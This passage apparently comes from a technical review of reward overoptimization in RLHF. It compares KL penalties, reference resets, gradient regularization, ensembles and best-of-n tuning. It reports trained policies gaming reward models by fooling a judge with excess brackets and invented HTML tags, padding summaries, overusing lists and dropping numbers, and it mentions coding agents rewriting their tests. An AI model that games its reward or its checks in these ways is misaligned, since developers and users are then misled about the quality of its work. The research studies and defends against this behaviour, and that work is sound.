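A fixed reference policy eventually limits useful changes along with harmful ones. With *reference resets*, developers replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals during training. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) after one round and to π_ref · exp(i·r/β) after i rounds, which is the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/i.

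Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained summarizers with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against the dataset's summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength did as well. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate stayed at about 82%.

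The two procedures have the same theoretical optimum, so the difference must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the steepness of the proxy reward around the policy. In one run, the *gradient norm*, which measures how fast the average proxy reward changes as the policy's parameters change, jumped after each reset and fell once the reward stopped rising. As the gradient norm fell, the reward model's predictions on the policy's current summaries became more accurate.

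The team then penalized steepness directly, without any KL penalty. If φ stands for the policy's parameters and J(φ) for its average proxy reward, this *gradient regularization* maximizes

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. This more than doubles the time each policy update takes. In the mathematics runs, however, generating the answers took far longer than the updates, so the total rose by only about 1%.

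A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable where the policy ends up. Gradient regularization doesn't limit this distance, but it steers the policy away from regions where a small change would sharply reduce the proxy reward. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a wrong answer only when it contains a particular pattern of brackets. Changing a bracket or two loses the marks, so the reward there is a narrow peak. By contrast, a correct answer tends to keep its score when the wording changes.

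According to the supporting theory, if the true reward changes gradually between similar outputs, a sudden jump in the proxy reward must be an error. For example, suppose a tenth of all pairs contain outputs so similar that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 2. The reward model's loss is then at least 0.013 above the lowest achievable value. (Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69.) The argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have. Errors can also change the proxy reward gradually. A reward model that adds a small bonus for every extra word, for instance, has no narrow peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect regions, although they did not observe this.

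The experiments compared the methods on general instructions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the final answers against reference answers. For GSM8K, the reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer and its format or from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows win rates for the instructions and test accuracy for GSM8K.

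| Regularization | Instructions, 1.5B policy | Instructions, 3B policy | Maths by rule, 0.5B | Maths by rule, 1.5B | Maths by judge, 0.5B | Maths by judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 21.7% | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 29.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

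The KL penalty was more useful when the policy could easily exploit the reward. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularization, and the penalty prevented this. The policies had learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags.

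The instruction results also go against the view that a KL penalty is just early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts, and the penalty still beat no regularization by 4 to 9 points across three model sizes. PPO may explain the conflict with the 2022 result, because its limit on each update restrained the earlier runs even without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so such a limit would have had no effect.

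Gradient regularization had the best result in every column, but reference resets did slightly better in the repetition of the 1.5B instruction experiment that had the most accurate reward model. The mathematics results are more reliable than the instruction results because test accuracy does not depend on a model's preferences.

### Staying where the reward model has data

Another alternative to a KL penalty is to check whether the output resembles the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training responses. A token counts as *supported* if the model gives it a positive probability after the preceding text. Neural networks rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, so a practical version needs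 a cut-off above zero.

During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates how much reward the policy can expect from each point in a response. The method keeps the usual target for this estimate at supported tokens and sets it to the lowest possible value at unsupported ones, regardless of how the reward model would score the finished response. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages the policy from moving toward responses that the reward model can judge accurately.

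To check whether the proxy is less reliable on unsupported responses, the team paired responses from training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about its normal test accuracy, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as ordinary training went on, and together these results are direct evidence of extremal error.

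The main experiment trained Alpaca-7B against proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. With behaviour-supported regularization, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxies, while most alternatives, including PPO with a KL penalty, overoptimized. Across several penalty strengths, the KL runs began to overoptimize at divergences where behaviour-supported regularization was still improving. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low throughout.

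Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealized version of their method, the policy improves at every step until it is the best of the supported policies, as measured by the proxy reward. If long summaries are common in the training data and the reward model overrates them, every token of a long summary is supported, and the method does not stop the policy from padding. Even among supported pairs, the proxy misjudged about a quarter. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model.

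Support is also a weak condition on a whole response, for the same reason that quantilizing each token was. With a cut-off of 1%, a 40-token summary could consist entirely of supported tokens and still have a probability as low as 10⁻⁸⁰ under the predictor. The measured difference in accuracy suggests that the test is still useful, but the test does not keep a policy close to typical training responses.

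### Setting the amount of selection from gold scores

Best-of-n has no penalty to adjust, so developers control selection through n. HedgeTune, an algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, chooses n using a sample of outputs that have both proxy and gold scores. It converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1 and estimates the average true reward r(u) at each rank. Best-of-n picks rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is the integral of r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

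∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

and HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that true reward and proxy rank have zero covariance among the selected outputs. The same kind of condition marked the turning point under a KL penalty.

The paper's example uses a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy and falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, the average reward is 0.19 with one draw. The equation puts the peak at n = 12.5, and the average is 0.68 with either 12 or 13 draws. It falls to 0.27 with 100 draws and 0.03 with 1,000.

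The algorithm relies on a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but the theorem needs a further condition, such as a true reward that rises and then falls only once as the proxy rank increases. Suppose that only summaries between the 60th and 80th percentiles and those in the top 0.1% are good. Best-of-n then returns a good summary 30% of the time at n = 3, 3% at n = 25 and 63% at n = 1,000. The equation has two solutions here, and one is close to the worst possible choice of n. Some of the paper's experiments had a related pattern, in which the true reward stayed flat or fell over small and medium n and then rose. A careful user would therefore plot the expected true reward over the whole range of n before trusting a solution.

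HedgeTune also needs gold scores, and its main test with trained reward models used about ten million of them, from 800 prompts with 12,600 scored responses each. A well-chosen n or degree of softness reached the peak and avoided the decline when overoptimization occurred, but when the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was not to select at all. The test shows that a good setting exists, but not that a small sample is enough to find it.

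Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tried smaller samples. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) extends soft best-of-n by scoring each candidate with a weighted sum of several models' scores. One weight sets how much the reference policy's probabilities count. A weight can be negative, in which case a high score from that model counts against a candidate. The algorithm samples candidates for a set of calibration questions, checks which candidates are correct and adjusts the weights to raise the expected share of correct selections.

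The team calibrated SLOP on 200 GSM8K questions with known answers and tested it on the other 1,119. Four small language models scored each candidate answer by the probability they assigned to it. The table shows accuracy averaged over candidate counts from 20 to 200 per question. The SLOP column reports the accuracy of always choosing the candidate with the highest weighted score, and the best-of-n column reports the accuracy of whichever simple scoring rule did best.

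| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP scored one to three points higher than best-of-n with the three weaker models but showed no gain with Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest. Two hundred questions were therefore enough to set four useful weights, at least when answers are easy to check. But the scorers were ordinary language models rather than reward models trained on preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about the biases in length and tone that affect a summarizer.

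In a separate experiment on multiple-choice science questions, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino controlled how often an artificial proxy was right. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, a version equivalent to HedgeTune ignored it. The full method gave it a negative weight and gained accuracy from its mistakes. Without gold answers, developers could not know that the proxy should get a negative weight.

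### Current training with automatic checks

Much recent reinforcement learning uses *verifiable rewards*, which come from automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one. Developers disagree about whether such training needs a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it so that their models could move further from the starting point, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also drops it, setting its coefficient β to zero. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability with limited data and allows the reference to be a moving average of recent policies, which works like a gradual reset. For learned reward models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty as typical.

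Experiments that removed the KL penalty fit this division. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed it from three training methods for Qwen3-1.7B and found relatively small differences in performance. Ackermann and colleagues found that removing it had almost no effect under the rule-based reward with their larger model. The case for omitting the penalty is weaker when the policy can tamper with the check, as coding agents do when they rewrite their tests.

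*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to tokens whose *advantage* is exactly zero. The advantage measures how much better or worse than expected an action turned out, so at these tokens the reward doesn't push the model in either direction. The method also trains the model to imitate the initial model's answers to general prompts. Both terms help preserve existing behaviour, but neither directly opposes the reward where it does push, so neither is designed to stop proxy gaming.

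### Which outcome the measurements support

Relocation is the hardest of the three outcomes to confirm because most of these experiments measured gold reward, win rate or accuracy and did not track features such as confidence and sycophancy. The table gives the outcome each result best supports and the main reason for doubt.

| Result | Outcome it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, Gao and colleagues | Less selection | Later runs found a benefit beyond early stopping |
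| Length correction, Rafailov and colleagues | Possible relocation | Nobody identified the feature that replaced length |
| Reference resets | More true reward for the same selection | One of four models did not improve |
| Gradient regularization | More true reward, perhaps for the same selection | The comparisons did not match policies by divergence |
| Behaviour-supported regularization | More true reward for the same selection | Errors on familiar kinds of output remain open to exploitation |
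| HedgeTune | Less selection | Finding the right amount may take many gold scores |
| SLOP | More true reward for the same number of draws | The gains are small and come from mathematics problems |

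## Do reward-model ensembles remove exploitable errors?

An ensemble changes the scores that outputs receive, whereas quantilizers and KL penalties restrict the policy and leave those scores unchanged. It rates each output with several reward models, so if one model overrates a summary, the others can still lower its score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues described in *Helping or Herding?* several kinds of gaming that their ensembles did not stop. How well an ensemble works depends largely on whether its members make the same mistakes.

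### Ways of combining the scores

The simplest rule for combining the members' scores takes their mean. Others take the median or the minimum, and Coste and colleagues call using the minimum worst-case optimization. A disagreement penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead.

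Suppose a summary has a true reward of 1 and five reward models score it. The table shows how each rule handles different patterns of error, with λ = 0.5.

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

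Averaging the scores of five reward models passes on a fifth of any one model's error, so a policy can still gain reward from a single faulty model if the error is large enough. Taking the median protects against one or two faulty models, but not three. The minimum overstates the true reward only if all five models do, but none of these rules helps when all five make the same error.

The bottom row shows the drawback of cautious scoring. The summary is as good as before, but one member gives it a low score, so the minimum and the disagreement penalty lower its overall score sharply. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum can reduce performance for this reason.

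Whether the penalty uses variance or standard deviation also matters. If one model in five overrates a summary by a points, the mean rises by 0.2a and the variance is 0.16a². With a variance penalty and λ = 0.5, the combined score still rises for any a below 2.5, by at most 0.125, but falls increasingly steeply for larger errors. The standard deviation is 0.4a, so subtracting it in full always lowers the score.

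This assumes that the scores are on a common scale, which ordinary training does not ensure. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a reward model could add five points to the score of every summary of one post without changing its loss. The ensemble's minimum might then always come from the member with the lowest offset for that post. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

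### How much error averaging can remove

Let J be the number of reward models. Suppose that each model's error has variance σ² and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

Var(mean error) = [ Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ² ] / J² = σ²( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ).

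With five models and ρ = 0.5, the variance is σ²(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6σ². As J grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ², so adding models cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ².

In the normal model of the summarizer, a single reward model's error had the same variance as the true reward, so half of every proxy gain was real. With five models, the real share rises to 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.63. It can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many models are added.

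The summarizer's error had two equal parts, one from length and one from a confident tone. The models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 if all the models overrate length in the same way but their errors about tone are independent. The table shows the expected result of best-of-16 in that case, again in standard deviations of true reward.

| Number of models | Real share of the proxy gain | True gain | Part due to length | Part due to tone |
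|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0 |

An ensemble of unlimited size does exactly as well as a single reward model with one of its two errors removed. An ensemble of five models achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement in true reward.

### Agreement does not show accuracy

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in August, work out how much an ensemble's internal disagreement says about its errors. They split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u that belongs to one model. If these parts are independent, then

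Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared part does not appear in the second formula at all. In the example with five models, the total error variance of σ² splits into 0.6σ² that remains in the mean and 0.4σ² that shows up as disagreement. A policy that selects for a high mean can exploit only the 0.6σ².

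High disagreement can therefore accompany a reliable mean, because independent errors cancel. Low disagreement can accompany a very unreliable one.

Their Proposition 4 shows that more careful analysis of the scores cannot solve this problem. For any feature h of the output that averages zero, adding h to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two situations. For instance, if all five models give long summaries an extra point, developers cannot tell from the scores whether long summaries are really a point better or all five models are wrong. They need outside evidence, such as human judgments or an automatic check of the answer, or an assumption about what form the shared error takes.

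The paper also limits how much best-of-n can exploit the error that remains. Assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian with parameter v, which equals its variance if the error is normal. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the errors of the n draws. For any λ > 0, exp(λ · max z) is at most the sum of the exp(λzᵢ), whose expected value is at most n · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

E[max z] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2,

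and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). (This λ is unrelated to the penalty strength.) The selected output's error cannot exceed the largest error among the draws, so the same limit applies to how much the ensemble overrates its choice, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The true reward lost by not picking the best of the n outputs is at most twice as large in expectation.

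For one model with σ = 1, the bound is 3.7 at n = 1,000. This is slightly looser than the KL-divergence bound of 3.4, but the proof is simple and also covers the loss against the best draw. Five models with ρ = 0.5 lower the bound to 2.9, and an unlimited number lower it to 2.6.

By the same formula, taking the best of 16 draws with one reward model has the same bound as taking the best of 102 with the ensemble of five. An ensemble of unlimited size reaches that bound at 256 draws. In this statistical model, an ensemble therefore allows more selection for a given bound, but the increase is limited as long as the members share any error.

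The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred and sub-Gaussian conditional on the search's history. Afrin and Shihab point out that training a policy can break this condition, because the policy may shift towards outputs on which all the models are badly calibrated.

### Five models that differ by a random seed

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In half the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

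The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. For ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance kept the gold reward from falling as n increased, with or without label noise. Taking the plain mean also prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by roughly 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of that improvement arises because the single-model runs had already passed their peak gold reward.

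Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 ended it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse. The ensemble therefore did more than imitate a strong KL penalty, because the policy kept gains that such a penalty would have prevented.

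The team also tracked disagreement among the five reward models during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized the mean score, but by only 20% under the variance penalty. This is good evidence that the policy was exploiting individual models and that the penalty stopped it. The measurement doesn't detect errors common to all five models, because those errors leave the variance unchanged.

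Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Coste and colleagues found that the benefit of ensembling added to the benefits of larger reward models and more data. Both findings fit the variance formula, in which each extra model matters less than the one before.

### Twenty-five models and the errors they share

Reward models built on the same pretrained network start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. They then trained each network as a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting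 as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

The 25 models' accuracies on ordinary test data varied by only about a percentage point. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, on both the Reddit summary and assistant tasks. When one model chose the best answer, others from the same pretraining run rated its choice more highly than models from other runs did, because they had inherited some of the same errors.

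The study compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from a single run. For Reddit summaries, it measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the reference policy.

| Scoring with 3-billion-parameter models | Win rate over the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
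| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Using reward models with different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. PaLM 2, a separate model that had not seen the preference data, also rated the ensembles above single models. The choice of rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Taking the minimum did worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better than the others with the smaller models on Reddit summaries.

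Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. The rating from the larger T5 model eventually fell in many runs that used a single reward model or an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it fell only for the smallest reward models. PaLM 2 detected more decline than the T5 evaluator, probably because the T5 evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble and shared some of its errors.

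Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for features that had become exaggerated. For these tests, they used the mean of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining.

- The share of assistant answers in list format rose to about 50%, against roughly 8% in the training comparisons. Labelers had not preferred lists, which were equally common among the winning and losing answers.
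- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing for gaps, also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault on accuracy.

The proposed explanation is that an ensemble's members tend to disagree on close calls near their training data, where the data leave room for more than one answer. Far from the data, they may all extend the same pattern in the same direction, so that they disagree least where their shared error is largest. For example, a slight preference for longer summaries among labelers becomes a strong preference in all five models once the policy writes summaries longer than any the models trained on.

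### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two papers' conclusions conflict more than their measurements do. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles alone could not prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning, and their best-of-n results supported the stronger claim. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 answers in best-of-n, about 3.2 nats, which may be too little selection to show a difference between averaging the ensemble's scores and using more cautious rules.

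The source of the preference labels probably matters most. Coste and colleagues took labels from a gold model and flipped some at random. Random flips don't favor any particular feature, so they are unlikely to give the five models the same bias. Averaging the models' scores or penalizing disagreement works well on errors the models don't share. Human labelers have consistent leanings, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, and every model trained on their choices learns them.

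Scoring outputs with a gold model also misses any error that the gold model shares with the proxies. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold model's score, while Eisenstein and colleagues also counted lists, characters and numbers in the outputs.

The two teams also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward over 3,000 PPO steps, so a policy at a given divergence might not yet have found the reward-model errors that would raise its score most. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL penalty strength, giving gaming more opportunity to appear. Neither team tested both kinds of label with the same training procedure, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

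### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Running an ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single reward model. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network, which keeps their parameters close enough to average. The models still differ in their learning rates, data order and the checkpoint at which reward training began.

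Parameter averaging favours features that the members have in common. In a simplified two-layer network, let p be the probability that a training run learns to use a certain feature. Averaging many models' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because the averaging scales the feature by p in each layer. A feature that one run in five learns therefore has a fifth of the weight of a feature that every run learns in an ordinary ensemble, but only a twenty-fifth in WARM, which averages parameters.

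Weight averaging suppresses errors specific to individual runs, such as memorized labelling mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, their weight-averaged model, WARM, reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. But if every run learns to reward length, averaging does not reduce that bias, and they acknowledge that WARM would probably replicate it.

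In the summarization experiments, a policy trained with WARM, against the average of six reward models, won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The judge was the same model that had labelled the training comparisons, so its biases did not count as errors. Ratings from a separate, larger reward model still collapsed under WARM, but later in training. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak rating, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

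WARM also lacks two advantages of an ordinary ensemble. It cannot combine models with different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most useful kind of diversity, and because it averages the models into one, there is no disagreement between them to penalize.

### Relocated, or never covered?

Lists and long summaries might have survived because the ensemble pushed the policy toward them, or because no member penalized them. A test that Lamparth and colleagues use for repairs to a single reward model can help distinguish these explanations. They optimize one policy for the original reward and another for the repaired reward, then compare a feature's average between the two. For an ensemble, the same test would compare policies trained against individual members with a policy trained against all of them together.

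Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the ensemble and against its individual members. Policies trained against three of the five members also wrote lists about half the time. The members' policies also wrote much longer Reddit summaries, and all of them left numbers out of news summaries. The ensemble therefore did not newly exaggerate these features, and most of the surviving gaming looks like the result of errors that ensembling never addressed.

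The policies trained on two of the ensemble's reward models apparently wrote fewer lists, so those two models may have rewarded lists less strongly. The mean still rewarded lists, as the other three models did. Using the minimum instead might have reduced the number of lists somewhat, but the published counts cover only the mean.

Some relocation could occur without showing up in such a comparison. In the best-of-16 example, replacing one model with five raised the part of the gain due to length from 0.62 to 0.70, an increase that would be easy to miss when policies are not matched by divergence. The cause is the same as when developers delete one error from a reward model.

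With a KL penalty of fixed strength, the normal model predicts no such shift. At β = 1, using five reward models instead of one reduces the rise in the average tone error from 0.5 to 0.1, while the length error still rises by 0.5. But developers may lower β when they use an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues found that the best KL penalty for WARM was weaker than for a single reward model, since the policy could safely move further. Halving β in the example doubles the rise in the length error to 1. An ensemble can thus increase exploitation of shared errors by making stronger optimization look safe.

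### Do models from different families make different errors?

The surviving errors may come from shared data and pretraining. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that building an ensemble from different companies' models to avoid this overlap helps less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a larger set of models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the analysis accounted for company and, where known, architecture. A Google model and a model from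 the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

Correlated errors distort automatic grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the grading overestimated weaker models' accuracy because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the reference model had made the same mistake.

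*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For J judges with average error correlation ρ, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) gives the number of independent judges with the same error variance. Here that is 9/(1 + 8 · 0.39), or about 2.2. At this correlation, adding more judges can never raise the number above 2.6.

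The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

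Choosing models from different families helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to two independent votes. The best single judge scored 95.5% on that test, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote.

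Some of the measured correlation could come from errors in the human labels. If the human majority is wrong about a pair of sentences, nine judges who are right all appear to make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that noise in the reference standard adds the same amount to every variance and covariance, which makes it indistinguishable from shared error. But even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

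Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern with reward models. Four models from three families, asked to select among 32 answers from a small language model, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The ensemble overrated the selected answer by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single reward model, when one language model wrote the answers, and by 0.69, compared with 1.27, when another did. The gap in quality between the selected answer and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble's scores can therefore become less inflated without its choices improving as much. These figures use another reward model as the standard of quality, which may make the shared error look larger than it is.

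That dependence is serious for open-ended questions. The team compared two reward models that might serve as the standard and found that the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, answers that scored higher under one model tended to score lower under the other, so the choice of standard could determine whether a feature of an answer counted as an error.

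Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because the final answer is right or wrong. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of drawing on five reward models, using 120 problems with 32 candidate answers each. Using all five models together raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The plain mean selected 12 correct answers. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the measured correlations each selected 13, and the best single model selected 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable, but the test had little power to separate the rules because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt. Excluding one unstable method, Kohli likewise found that better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

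Afrin and Shihab also tried to use their theory to derive a guarantee for the mathematics problems without assuming normally distributed errors. They estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of answers, and the resulting guarantee was no tighter than the limits already set by scores lying between 0 and 1. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

Kohli estimates that reducing the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Ten human labels per item were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, assuming the labelers were interchangeable. Adding a few human judgments to a panel may therefore contribute more new information than adding another language model, though Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would achieve this in practice.

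## Does penalizing uncertain rewards stop a policy from exploiting them?

Disagreement among reward models is one way to estimate how unreliable a score is. Uncertainty-aware rewards extend this idea by estimating the uncertainty of each score, often from a single reward model, and lowering the least certain scores. The rationale comes from decision analysis.

### The option that looks best is usually overrated

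Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, each estimate is right on average, and they pick the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option's estimate will exceed its true value on average, unless the errors are too small to affect the choice. This happens because the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, which on average equals the best option's true value. That value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

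According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the expected disappointment is 0.85 with three equally good options and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and about 2 with thirty options. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but less than the paper originally reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler raised the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, where the best option is chosen 73% of the time. Best-of-n is the same procedure with more options, and the optimizer's curse is another name for the regressional effect.

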